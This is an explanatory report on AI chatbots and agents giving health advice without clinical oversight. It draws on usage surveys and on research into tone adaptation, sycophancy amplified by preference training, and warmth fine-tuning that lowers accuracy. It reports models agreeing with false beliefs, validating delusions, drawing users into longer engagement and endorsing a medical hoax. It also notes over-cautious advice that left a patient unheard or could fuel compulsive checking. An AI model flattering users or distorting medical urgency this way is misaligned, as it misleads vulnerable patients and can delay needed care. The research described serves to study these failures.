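# Risks of autonomous AI agents giving emotionally sensitive health advice without clinical oversight

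## What these agents are and why people take health worries to them

An AI health agent uses a language model to answer a person's questions about illness, medicines or distress, and sometimes acts on the answer. Most people who use one use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini, with no doctor or nurse involved. About a third of American adults now do this. The systems are cheap, quick and available all night, and many adjust their wording to how the user seems to feel, so a frightened person tends to get a gentle answer. Clinicians worry that the answer may be wrong and that nobody might notice.

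### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, each a likely continuation of the text before it. Developers first adjust the program's internal numbers using an enormous quantity of text, then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text. The model learns medicine from patterns in textbooks, research papers and forum posts rather than from rules written by developers, so it can explain a blood test fluently but can also state something false in the same even tone.

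A model on its own turns one input into one output. An agent combines a model with other components. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies and counted a system as an agent if it did at least one of the following: worked in steps, with each result shaping the next; used outside tools or databases; kept a memory of the task; or divided the work among several components. Asking a general-purpose model a medical question did not qualify. *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* (Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter definition, which required planning, memory, outside tools and a loop in which the system corrects itself, and excluded ordinary chatbots. Only 43 studies met this definition. Most were run in simulations or laboratories, and few measured safety or patient outcomes.

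Consumer products have since blurred this line. A chatbot that remembers last week's conversation, searches the web and opens a connected medical record passes the test that Xu and colleagues set, though its user still sees a chat window. A broad definition of "agent" is therefore more useful for health advice. It covers any system built on a language model that pursues a task over several steps, and that may also remember the user, use tools or take actions.

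Such an agent is autonomous to the extent that it completes a request without a human approving the intermediate steps. Autonomy in this sense doesn't imply consciousness or will, and it has little to do with sophistication. A simple chatbot that sends every reply straight to a patient is highly autonomous, while an elaborate system that drafts letters for a doctor to sign is hardly autonomous.

How much this matters depends on what the agent does. At the mild end, it gives general information, such as what a drug is for or what counts as a normal pulse, which is the same for everybody and easy to check elsewhere. Personal advice applies that information to one person, for example to judge whether a test result matters given their medicines or whether their pain can wait until Monday. At the far end, the agent takes actions such as renewing a prescription, as systems in Utah pilot programmes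 do. Hospitals and clinics are also getting agents that can act. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, from November 2026, introduced agents that operate healthcare software. This product is for organisations and is separate from the chatbot that patients use at home.

People move along this scale easily, often within one conversation. In an early 2026 poll by KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, 27% of adults had used AI in the past year to look up symptoms or conditions, 19% to have a test result or diagnosis explained, and 16% to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek care. That last use is triage, which means deciding how urgently a person needs care and where. It can look like a request for information, but a wrong answer can keep someone who should be in hospital at home.

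### What a clinician would add

Clinical oversight means that a licensed clinician reviews the agent's advice or actions. If a doctor must approve each answer or prescription before it takes effect, errors are caught in time, but the patient has to wait and the doctor has more to read. A clinician can instead read the exchange after the answer has gone out and call the person back. This avoids the delay but helps only if the harm is slow. Clinicians can also check a sample of exchanges for recurring faults, which can improve the system for later users but doesn't help anyone whose conversation wasn't sampled. Xu and colleagues hold that healthcare agents need mechanisms that let clinicians review their output and keep the final authority.

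A consumer chatbot usually works without any of these. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a "physician-informed design", but a physician who advises on a product has not seen its answers to a particular person.

Suppose a man of 58 wakes at two in the morning with a tight chest. He tells an AI agent that he is probably just anxious and does not want to wake his wife. A telephone nurse would ask when the tightness started, whether it spreads to his arm or jaw, whether he is sweating or short of breath, what medicines he takes and whether he has had heart trouble. The nurse would also hear how he breathes between words, and would treat "probably just anxious" as a guess to test. If his answers pointed to the heart, the nurse would send an ambulance and stay on the line. Hospital staff would then record his heart's electrical activity and test his blood, because a description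 alone cannot rule out a heart attack.

An agent can ask all the nurse's questions, and a good one may. It may also accept the man's own explanation, since that is what he typed, and help him calm down. It cannot examine him, and usually it cannot send anyone or ring back in ten minutes. If he closes the app, no one knows that the conversation took place. He needs escalation, meaning that the agent passes the case to a human or directs him to emergency help. He may be in crisis, a state in which a person may soon come to serious harm. The term covers medical emergencies, active suicidal thinking and psychosis.

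Margaret Lozovatsky of the American Medical Association said in *Using an AI chatbot for therapy or health advice* (Santhanam, August 2025) that chatbots cannot see a person's medical history and have no clinical judgement. Users can now connect their records to some products, so the first objection no longer always holds. But a record from last spring does not show how a user looks tonight, and it does not give anyone a duty to find out.

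### Why the person's state matters

Health advice is emotionally sensitive when its effect depends on the person's state of mind. Fear and shame affect what people disclose. A man with chest pain may play down his symptoms, while someone else may tell a chatbot something they have told nobody. Someone in a panic may take in one reassuring sentence and miss the warning after it. State of mind also affects whether people then call for help, go back to sleep or ask the same question again.

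*More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports on 25 patients who kept diaries of their use of language models for four weeks. They used the models to weigh decisions and understand jargon, and for comfort and company while they waited and worried. The study is small, and the researchers told participants at the outset that the tools do not replace medical care, so people without that warning may rely on them more. Still, the findings suggest that medical and emotional questions often arise together, which makes it hard to build an agent that addresses only one.

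In the KFF poll, people who had used AI about their mental health were also less likely to follow up with a professional than those who had used it about their physical health. Of the mental health users, 42% later saw a mental health professional, while 58% of the physical health users saw a doctor or other provider. Many of those who did not follow up presumably had no need to.

### The products

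People mostly use general-purpose AI tools for health questions. Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* reports a late-2025 survey by the polling company Gallup and the nonprofit West Health. The tools people most often named using for health were general systems such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot (61%), followed by AI features in web search, such as Google's summaries (55%). Some users therefore get AI health information without seeking it. People also bring questions about distress to companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which offer a persona to talk to.

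Health-specific versions are newer. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 as a separate space within ChatGPT where users can connect their health data and apps. It opened to US adults on the web and on Apple's mobile devices from 23 July, and in November Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) reported that OpenAI had extended it to more devices. Researchers have tested how well it judges urgency. According to KFF, several large technology companies had launched health products by March 2026 and were inviting people to upload their records.

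### How many people use them

The Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) has the newest broad figure for adults. It surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. KFF's poll of February and March found that 32% had used AI for health in the past year, 29% for physical health and 16% for mental health. Raynes and Maese found a lower figure, 25%, for October to December 2025. Regular use is growing fast. Another KFF poll (2026), from May, found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

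Survey wording affects these numbers a good deal. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), based on a February survey, reports that only 20% of adults use chatbots "to get medical advice". Four months of growth is unlikely to explain the gap between 20% and 34%. It is more likely that many people who ask a chatbot about their lab results do not think of the reply as advice.

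Use for emotional support is even harder to count. In the February survey, 10% of adults said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% said they use them for companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the share for support at one in five among adults under 30. On a January 2026 panel summarised in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, the psychiatrist John Torous put the figure at one in three people, using a broad definition.

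Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND led two national surveys of people aged 12 to 21. The first, published in JAMA Network Open, had 1,058 respondents in February and March 2025 (Psychiatric News, *More Than One in Eight U.S. Youth Use AI Chatbots*). It found that 13.1% had used generative AI for mental health advice, including 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21 (HealthDay, *13 Percent of U.S. Teens, Young Adults Use Generative AI*, 2025). The second, reported in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,009 young people in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had used AI this way, or about 8.2 million nationwide. Of these users, 63.3% had told no one.

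The rise looks a little less dramatic given how often users sought such advice. In the earlier survey, 65.5% of users sought it monthly; in the later one, 42.8% did so at least monthly. Both figures work out to roughly 8 or 9% of all young people. Most of the growth therefore seems to have come from occasional users, although samples of a thousand are too small to confirm this.

Among young users, 91.7% called the advice somewhat or very helpful, but RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) treats this rating with caution because chatbots tend to flatter. The wider public is more doubtful. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, found that 36% of adults think chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for depression, 17% think they do more to help, and a third are unsure. Adults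 under 30 use chatbots for support the most, but they were more pessimistic than older adults about the effect on people who use them for loneliness, with 49% saying chatbots do more to hurt. These figures reflect opinions about harm and don't measure the harm itself.

### The reasons people give

People most often take health questions to AI because they want a fast answer. Among the AI health users in KFF's March report, 65% named quick or immediate advice as a major reason, 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, and 28% had received test results before they could discuss them with one. PBS News reports that about four in ten recent users in the Gallup survey wanted help outside business hours.

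Cost and waiting are major reasons for a smaller share of users. KFF found that 19% of users cited the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% cited the lack of a regular provider or an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% cited the lack of a provider or appointment, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. In the Gallup survey, 32% of recent users in households earning under $24,000 a year had turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more.

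People also take health worries to AI because they want privacy from other people. Thirty-six per cent of KFF's users felt more comfortable looking up health questions privately. West Health reports that 18% of recent users were too embarrassed to talk to a person, and 21% had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider. Privacy from the company is a separate concern. 77% of adults told KFF that they worry about medical information given to AI tools, yet 41% of AI health users had uploaded some.

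### The case for agents without a clinician

The best argument for these agents is that people who can't easily reach a doctor may otherwise have only a search engine, or nothing. Santhanam lists the obstacles that can keep Americans from getting a doctor's advice: insurance, price, the wait for an appointment, stigma and transportation. In KFF's poll, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. An agent that is right most of the time and tells people when to go to hospital could leave them better off than no advice would, even if a good doctor would have done better. If a clinician had to review every answer, these users might get no answer at all.

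People who have a doctor can benefit too. In the Gallup survey, 46% of those who had used AI for health said it made them more confident in talking to a provider, and 22% said it helped them identify a problem earlier. The National Academy of Medicine's panel was firm that chatbots cannot replace therapy or handle a crisis, but it judged ChatGPT and Gemini good at pointing people in distress to mental health resources.

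But the argument fits only some of the users. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. McBain and colleagues report that young people who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician were more likely than others to consult a chatbot about it. Of the recent users Gallup surveyed, 84% still saw a provider. If 19% of the users KFF surveyed turned to AI largely because of cost, they represent about 6% of all adults, or some 16 million people. That is enough to take seriously, but they are a minority of those now asking.

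The rest use the agent alongside ordinary care or instead of it. Fourteen per cent of recent users told Gallup that AI advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese project this to 14 million adults, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that only a quarter of adults have ever used AI for health. Fourteen million is 14% of 100 million people, but a quarter of US adults is fewer than 70 million, so the percentage is the safer figure. Not every skipped visit was harmful, since some would have been unnecessary.

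Whether an agent is better than nothing depends on what it says and what the person would have done without it. If the man with the tight chest would have gone back to sleep, an agent that told him to call an ambulance could have saved his life. But if he would have become frightened enough to wake his wife, a calm, plausible reply about anxiety would be worse than no reply.

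## How an agent reads a person's emotional state and adjusts its tone

Tone adaptation means changing the wording, warmth or directness of a reply to suit the user's apparent emotional state. A man who reports a tight chest may get a calm answer or an urgent one, depending on what the model infers from a few typed sentences and how its developer trained it to respond. Adapting the tone can help a frightened person take in advice, provided that the inference is right and the advice itself stays the same.

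### What the agent has to go on

Mostly the agent has text, which leaves out the man's breathing, his face and how long he hesitated before typing.

Some agents also use sound or video. *Artificial Empathy in Therapy and Healthcare* (Jia, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence, in which microphones and cameras collect signals, a processor decodes them, and the system generates a response that the person then reacts to. Using more signals can also lead to more mistakes. In *Embodied Empathy* (2026), a small study of therapy avatars that mirror the user's emotion, many users found the mirroring appropriate, but some reported exaggerated responses, and one noticed avatars reacting to neutral input.

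The third source is memory. Some products store a user profile or past conversations and give them to the model with the new message, but this doesn't always work well. One patient who kept a diary for Cao and colleagues complained that the model lost the previous day's question and contradicted that day's advice.

### Inference without a separate detector

The language model that writes a chatbot's replies usually also detects the user's emotional state, without a separate component that first labels the user "anxious". It can do this because predicting what a frightened person will write next requires some internal representation of fear. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's own models. They had the model write stories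 about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, recorded its internal activity as it processed those stories, and extracted a characteristic pattern for each emotion. They then measured how strongly each pattern appeared when the model processed new messages.

The patterns tracked the meaning of a message as well as its emotional words. In one test, a cheerful user reported that a painkiller had taken all the pain away and asked for help getting more. When the researchers changed only the dose, from safe to life-threatening, the pattern for "terrified" grew stronger, although the user still claimed to feel great. In another test, a user was sure that weeks of sharp chest pains were nothing to worry about, and the reply opened with a warning.

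The tone of the model's reply was partly independent of the user's emotional state. Across eight messages, the model's internal pattern for "loving" rose just before the reply began, whatever the user had expressed. Internal activity at that point also predicted the reply's emotional tone better (a correlation of 0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (0.59). A warm reply is therefore weak evidence that the model has identified the user's emotional state correctly, because it seems to reply warmly by default.

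According to *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025), models' internal activity distinguishes emotions much more clearly than their answers do. A reply can miss someone's distress even though the model holds the information needed to recognise it.

### Instructions, settings and memory

The company operating an agent usually gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that may include a role, before the user types anything. In *What Users Cannot See* (September 2026), Chi, Ganesan and colleagues tested how much a short role description affects a model's replies. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice. The model answered each post three times, once with no system prompt, once as the writer's close friend and once as the writer's licensed therapist. Two other AI models scored the replies for soothing, reframing (offering another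 way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the writer's view of what happened or who was to blame).

The friend and therapist roles both made the model's replies more soothing. But the friend role also produced more endorsement and less reframing, while the therapist role did the reverse. These shifts were small, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation, but they affected what the model agreed with as well as how it sounded. The 94 members of the public who rated a sample of the replies found the two roles about equally helpful.

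Users can add their own instructions. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, followed 18 US adults who used general chatbots for emotional support. Many had written instructions against "glazing", slang for flattery. Some said they had to keep correcting the chatbot, which is hardest when a person is upset.

Stored memory can work against such instructions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.2, by placing a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before that user's message. The study measured one form of sycophancy, agreeing with a claim that called for correction. The profile raised the rate of such replies by 6.97 percentage points on average, with increases of 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little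 difference.

How open a person seemed to correction mattered even more. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from writers who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from writers who seemed open to it. This is worrying for health advice because people who have decided that a symptom is harmless may most need to hear otherwise.

### How training comes to favour supportive replies

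Developers commonly show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. They use many of these choices to build a reward model, a program that scores replies, and then train the language model to produce replies that score highly. If raters tend to choose the reply that agrees with the user, the reward model will tend to score those replies higher.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes this tendency stronger. In an idealised version of the process, the new probability of each reply is proportional to

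old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common whenever agreeing replies have a higher average value of e^(β × reward) than correcting replies do.

Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply over the correcting one 55 times out of 100. In the standard statistical model of such choices, the agreeing reply's reward is higher by the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2. If the untrained model agreed 30% of the time, training with β = 5 would raise that to about 54%, and β = 10 would raise it to about 76%. A slight preference among raters can therefore make the model agree much more often. The effect is much smaller if the model was already nearly certain to correct the user. A model that agreed 1% of the time would still agree less than 3% of the time after training with β = 5.

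Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked three large sets of human choices to see whether raters prefer agreeable replies. The share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Ties were the most common result, and the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But when users made wrong claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in one dataset and slightly negative in another. People therefore don't always reward flattery, though Shapira and colleagues' analysis suggests that even a small gap can matter.

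AI graders can introduce the same bias. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rules for "social harmony", the rules rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on rules for 20 such values. The model agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% when the rules favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, while 20 randomly chosen values had mixed effects. Still, a developer who asks for "supportive" replies may get more agreement than intended. Further training on replies rewritten to sound warmer, known as warmth fine-tuning, carries a similar risk.

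### Whether commercial engagement pushes the same way

Vecchione and colleagues argue that business incentives add to this pressure. Companies benefit from frequent use, and people return to a chatbot that listens and agrees. Companies therefore have a reason to make chatbots tell people by default that their feelings or beliefs make sense, and little reason to help a conversation end. One participant complained that the chatbot "won't let you have the last word", and another compared the questions at the end of each chat to techniques used by social media. These accounts are good evidence of what users experienced, but we cannot learn from them why a company built its product that way.

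In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI states that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign of usefulness. But people may return every day because a product is useful or because they feel unable to cope without it, and return rates don't distinguish between these reasons. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI had optimised the chatbot to raise interaction rates.

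OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 after users complained of excessive validation, which suggests that engagement was not its only concern. However, Vecchione and colleagues quote a review in which OpenAI admitted that it had not treated the problem as a reason to stop the launch.

Companies' interest in engagement can't fully explain why models are agreeable. In one dataset, paid crowdworkers were more likely to choose agreeable replies even though they had no stake in whether a user came back. The 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested all came from large companies, yet their rates of inappropriate agreement without a profile ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Commercial pressure probably matters most after training has produced an agreeable model, because it gives the company less reason to make the model less agreeable.

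### Where the reading fails

Distress that a person doesn't express is hard to detect. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier to use a language model's internal activity to identify which of 15 emotions a character had. The classifier was right 71% of the time when the character expressed the emotion naturally, but only 39% when the character kept to a neutral topic. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. These figures may overstate the classifier's accuracy, because it picked up little recognisable emotion in ordinary documents.

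A short, toneless message could come from someone who is calm, exhausted or numb, or who just types that way to a machine. People often send chatbots single words or change the subject without explanation, so an agent can infer very little from curtness that would worry a friend.

Cultural differences can also make emotion harder to recognise. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) found that models' representations of emotion carried over to eight datasets in five languages, which suggests that the basic categories are not confined to English. But fear is easier to recognise in a sentence that expresses it than in someone who has learned to speak of a sore stomach instead. An immigrant to the United States who took part in Vecchione and colleagues' study suspected that the chatbot might have a Western bias but could not tell, because they had only asked it about life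 in America.

An agent can also misjudge what a person wants. One of Cao and colleagues' patients asked for advice on care at home and was repeatedly told to see a doctor. The advice may have been sound, but the patient felt unheard.

Feelings change during a conversation. *CPM-MultiAgent* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates patients for training nurses and updates ten emotions after each thing the nurse says. It distinguishes fear of a credible threat from nervousness about waiting and uncertainty. It also assumes that reassurance may not bring relief while the patient's concern is unresolved. An agent that reads "ok, thanks" as relief may therefore stop too early. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting internal record of a speaker's mood in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model can access earlier messages, but its emotion patterns mostly reflect the passage it is processing.

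### Sympathy at the wrong moments

Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, examined how models respond to patients' emotional cues over a whole conversation. They started with 1,800 transcripts in which volunteers acted out medical scenarios and asked GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B or Command R+ what to do. They then chose 12 of the longest conversations from two of the ten scenarios. For each model in each scenario, they chose one in which the volunteer reached the right decision and one in which the volunteer didn't.

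Two experts rated the conversations without knowing which model had written the replies or what the volunteer had decided. They adapted an instrument designed for selecting medical students and gave each conversation a minus, a zero or a plus on four qualities: sensitivity (empathy, validation and a feeling of safety), structuring (organising the conversation and asking for what mattered), non-intrusiveness (respecting and involving the patient) and non-hostility. Their initial ratings agreed fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.75), and they settled the differences by discussion.

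The models were polite but not reliably sensitive. For sensitivity, Llama 3 70B received two pluses and two minuses, and GPT-4o received one plus, two zeros and a minus. The models sometimes wrote that they were "sorry to hear" about the first complaint, then later gave potentially distressing information without similar words. In one conversation, a user with months of severe abdominal pain asked whether it needed attention that day, and the model apologized for finding no relevant information.

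Structuring was the weakest quality overall. The models rarely asked targeted questions, so users had to sort through the information and judge the urgency themselves while managing their worry. Amelung and colleagues therefore recommend improving how models gather and present information rather than training them to offer more condolences.

The sample is tiny, the volunteers weren't ill, no doctors did the same task for comparison, and all three models date from 2024. Newer models may time their sympathy better. But the study identifies a problem with timing that a test of single replies would miss, because the same sympathetic sentence can be right at one point in a conversation and useless at another.

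### When a reply strengthens the emotion

A reply can also make distress worse. Chi and colleagues found emotional amplification, meaning language that intensified the feeling in the user's post, in 18.6% of GPT-5.6 Luna's replies. Soothing language was far more common, and the same reply could do both. The friend role mainly increased agreement with the user's interpretation, often in a measured tone, and did not reliably increase amplification.

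When an agent agrees with a person's belief, the agreement is easy to miss because it can sound as kind as validating a feeling. "It makes sense that you're frightened" validates a feeling, while "you're right, your doctor doesn't care" endorses a belief. Members of the public spotted only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained raters had both identified. Even the trained raters agreed with each other less about endorsement than about soothing.

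Chi and colleagues studied only first replies and did not measure how anyone felt afterwards. Evidence about longer exchanges is mostly anecdotal. One participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study reported that a chatbot's continued questions "really made me spiral worse", and that talking to a human therapist resolved the matter. Excessive caution may have a similar effect. *Position: The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) warns that advice to monitor symptoms of a very unlikely illness can encourage compulsive checking.

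### Changing the wording without changing the advice

When an agent adapts its tone well, it changes how it presents its advice but not the facts or the urgency. Current models do not fully separate tone from substance. When Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened the "loving" pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model stopped questioning a user's belief that their paintings predicted disasters and called it a gift. When they suppressed the "calm" pattern, the model ordered the same user to see a psychiatrist immediately.

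Ordinary changes in a patient's wording can have a similar effect. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote medical cases in a more emotional or colloquial style while trying to preserve the medical content. They asked models and physicians whether the patient could manage at home, should be seen in person, or needed a test or referral. GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority answer 91.7% of the time on the original cases, but its accuracy fell by 10.11 percentage points on the emotional versions. Some rewrites may have changed the medical content, so the researchers also looked only at cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. In those cases, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by an average of 3.6 points across changes of tone and gender, while individual physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points.

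Suppose two 41-year-old women each find a small, painless lump in one breast. Both tell an AI agent that they noticed it on Monday and that an aunt had breast cancer. One asks what it might be and whether to have it checked. The other writes at midnight that she can't stop touching it, asks "what if it's cancer?" three times and begs the agent to tell her it's nothing.

Both women need the same advice. Most breast lumps are not cancer, but some are, and nobody can tell which from a description. Each should ring her doctor in the morning and ask to be examined soon. The agent should ask both women about changes to the skin or nipple, and tell them that a hot, red, swollen breast with a fever needs same-day care.

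The calm woman can probably take in all the information at once. Her reply might start with the possible causes, including cysts, benign growths and cancer, then describe the examination and end with the appointment. The other woman's reply should give the appointment first, in case she stops reading. It might begin, "Finding a lump is frightening. Please ring your doctor in the morning and ask to have it examined." It should then explain, again with some sympathy, that most lumps are harmless but that cancer is still possible. After that it should ask one question and hold back the list of causes until she wants it.

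If a woman sounds desperate, telling her that it's nothing would misstate the facts, and sending her to an emergency department because of her tone would overstate the urgency. The agent may also understate the urgency for another woman and suggest that she wait and see because she sounds calm.

Panic can also lead a person to mention facts that belong in the assessment. *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a test of medical conversations, includes scripts for an anxious and a calm patient with abdominal trouble. In the sample lines, only the anxious patient mentions a father who had abdominal cancer. That family history could justify different advice, though the anxiety alone would not. Likewise, if the woman with the lump adds that she hasn't slept or eaten since Monday, she needs help with that too.

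## How a warmer tone can make the advice less accurate

Training a model to sound warmer can make its answers less accurate, even when the training replies keep the same facts. The main evidence is Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). The researchers trained five models to sound warmer, and all five then made more mistakes. Other researchers have since disputed how much of the drop in accuracy came from the warmth itself. Several teams have also tested what models do when a patient argues with correct medical advice.

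### How the experiment worked

The five models, all from 2024, are Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o. The figure before the B in some names is the model's size in billions of adjustable numbers, so Llama-3.1-8B is a small model.

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations from a public collection and asked GPT-4o to make the 3,667 replies more caring and informal while keeping exactly the same meaning and facts. They checked 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals. The conversations included factual questions, requests for advice, creative writing and refusals, so that models trained on them would not learn to be warm about only one kind of request. The researchers then trained each model on the warmer replies and compared the original with the version trained on two passes through them, because further training added little warmth.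 Human raters agreed that the trained versions sounded warmer.

Each original model and its warm version answered the same questions from four tests. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and Disinfo checks whether a model will promote conspiracy theories. MedQA contains questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. The researchers reworded these to sound more like a chatbot user, so that "a 15-year-old boy presents with" became "my brother, a 15-year-old". They used 500 questions from each test except Disinfo, which has only 125. GPT-4o marked the answers, and people checked a sample of its marks.

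The researchers also added sentences to the questions. Some expressed sadness, anger or happiness. Others expressed closeness or deference to the model, or indicated how much was at stake. In another set, the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

### How many more mistakes the warm models made

On the plain questions, the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tests. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. After the researchers controlled for differences between models and tests, the average rise was 7.43 points.

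| What the message contained | Rise in errors after warmth training (percentage points) | Extra wrong answers per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question only, all four tests | 7.43 | 74 |
| Question only, MedQA | 8.6 | 86 |
| Question and any emotion | 8.87 | 89 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 | 119 |
| Question and a false belief | 11 | 110 |
| Question, emotion and a false belief | 12.1 | 121 |

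Each figure is the gap between the warm models and their originals on the same questions. The warm models made about 74 more errors per 1,000 than the originals when users did not express sadness, and sadness widened that gap by about 45, to 119. Anger and happiness had no significant effect, and when users expressed deference to the model, the gap narrowed to 5.24 percentage points. Only the MedQA row is specifically medical. The sadness figure covers all four tests, so it doesn't measure how often a warm model would mislead a sad patient.

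The paper's abstract reports a much larger rise in errors, of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the main text does not explain this range. The average rise is below 10 points for plain questions and only 12.1 points even for questions that combine emotion with a false belief. The range most likely describes particular models under particular conditions, since the paper's charts show much larger losses for Qwen-2.5-32B than for GPT-4o. A range of 7 to 12 points is a better guide to the average effect.

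Some of these errors could be dangerous. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the research (2026), published under the same title, most models correctly say that coughing to prevent a heart attack is a hoax, but a warm model might answer that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief". The man with the tight chest could take that as a reason to stay in bed.

### Checks for other causes

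Retraining can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues looked for other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of maths problems, except that Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Warmth training had therefore not made most of the models worse at everything or removed their safeguards.

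The warm models' replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies were more often wrong. But adjusting for length reduced the average gap in error rates only slightly, from 7.43 points to 6.99.

In the most informative check, the researchers trained models to be cold by rewriting the replies in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral style and training Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o on them. Depending on the model and the condition, errors rose by up to 3 points or fell by up to 13. The cold models learned from the same conversations without the same loss of accuracy, which suggests that warmth caused the loss. The evidence is not conclusive, because the two sets of replies may differ in other ways. For instance, learning to be direct might itself make a model more accurate.

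Finally, the researchers gave the original versions of these three models a system prompt with instructions to be warm. Accuracy often fell, but by less and less consistently than after training. The drops were largest when the user stated a false belief, reaching 14 points for Qwen-2.5-32B and 12 for Llama-3.1-70B. This matters because a company can add such an instruction without retraining the model.

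### Whether warmth or retraining did the damage

The experiment is an imperfect guide to current products. The models are about two years old, and the researchers made them warmer by training them on a small set of replies. Large companies use more elaborate training, which may also reward accuracy. Each test was a single message and reply, and real users may rarely combine a factual question with an emotional disclosure. But companion apps may train their models on conversations that are far more intimate, which could make the problem worse.

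A more serious objection concerns what made the models less accurate. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that the experiment should have included a comparison with models trained on the same conversations with the replies left in their original tone. They rebuilt the training set with 15,870 conversations and used it to train three small models, including Llama-3.1-8B.

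Training on the original replies lowered scores about as much as training on the warm ones. Llama-3.1-8B's MedQA score fell from 59% to 57% with the original replies and to 56% with the warm ones. The score for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 68% to 58% with the original replies and to 59% with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the decline came from training on conversations unlike the test questions.

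Both findings may be right. Any retraining seems to harm small models more, and Llama-3.1-8B was also the only model that lost general knowledge in the *Nature* experiment. Shi and colleagues did not retrain any larger models, and they used about ten times as many conversations. Their results are a good reason to doubt that warmth caused much of the damage in small models, but they don't explain why three larger models lost accuracy after training on warm replies and not after training on cold ones.

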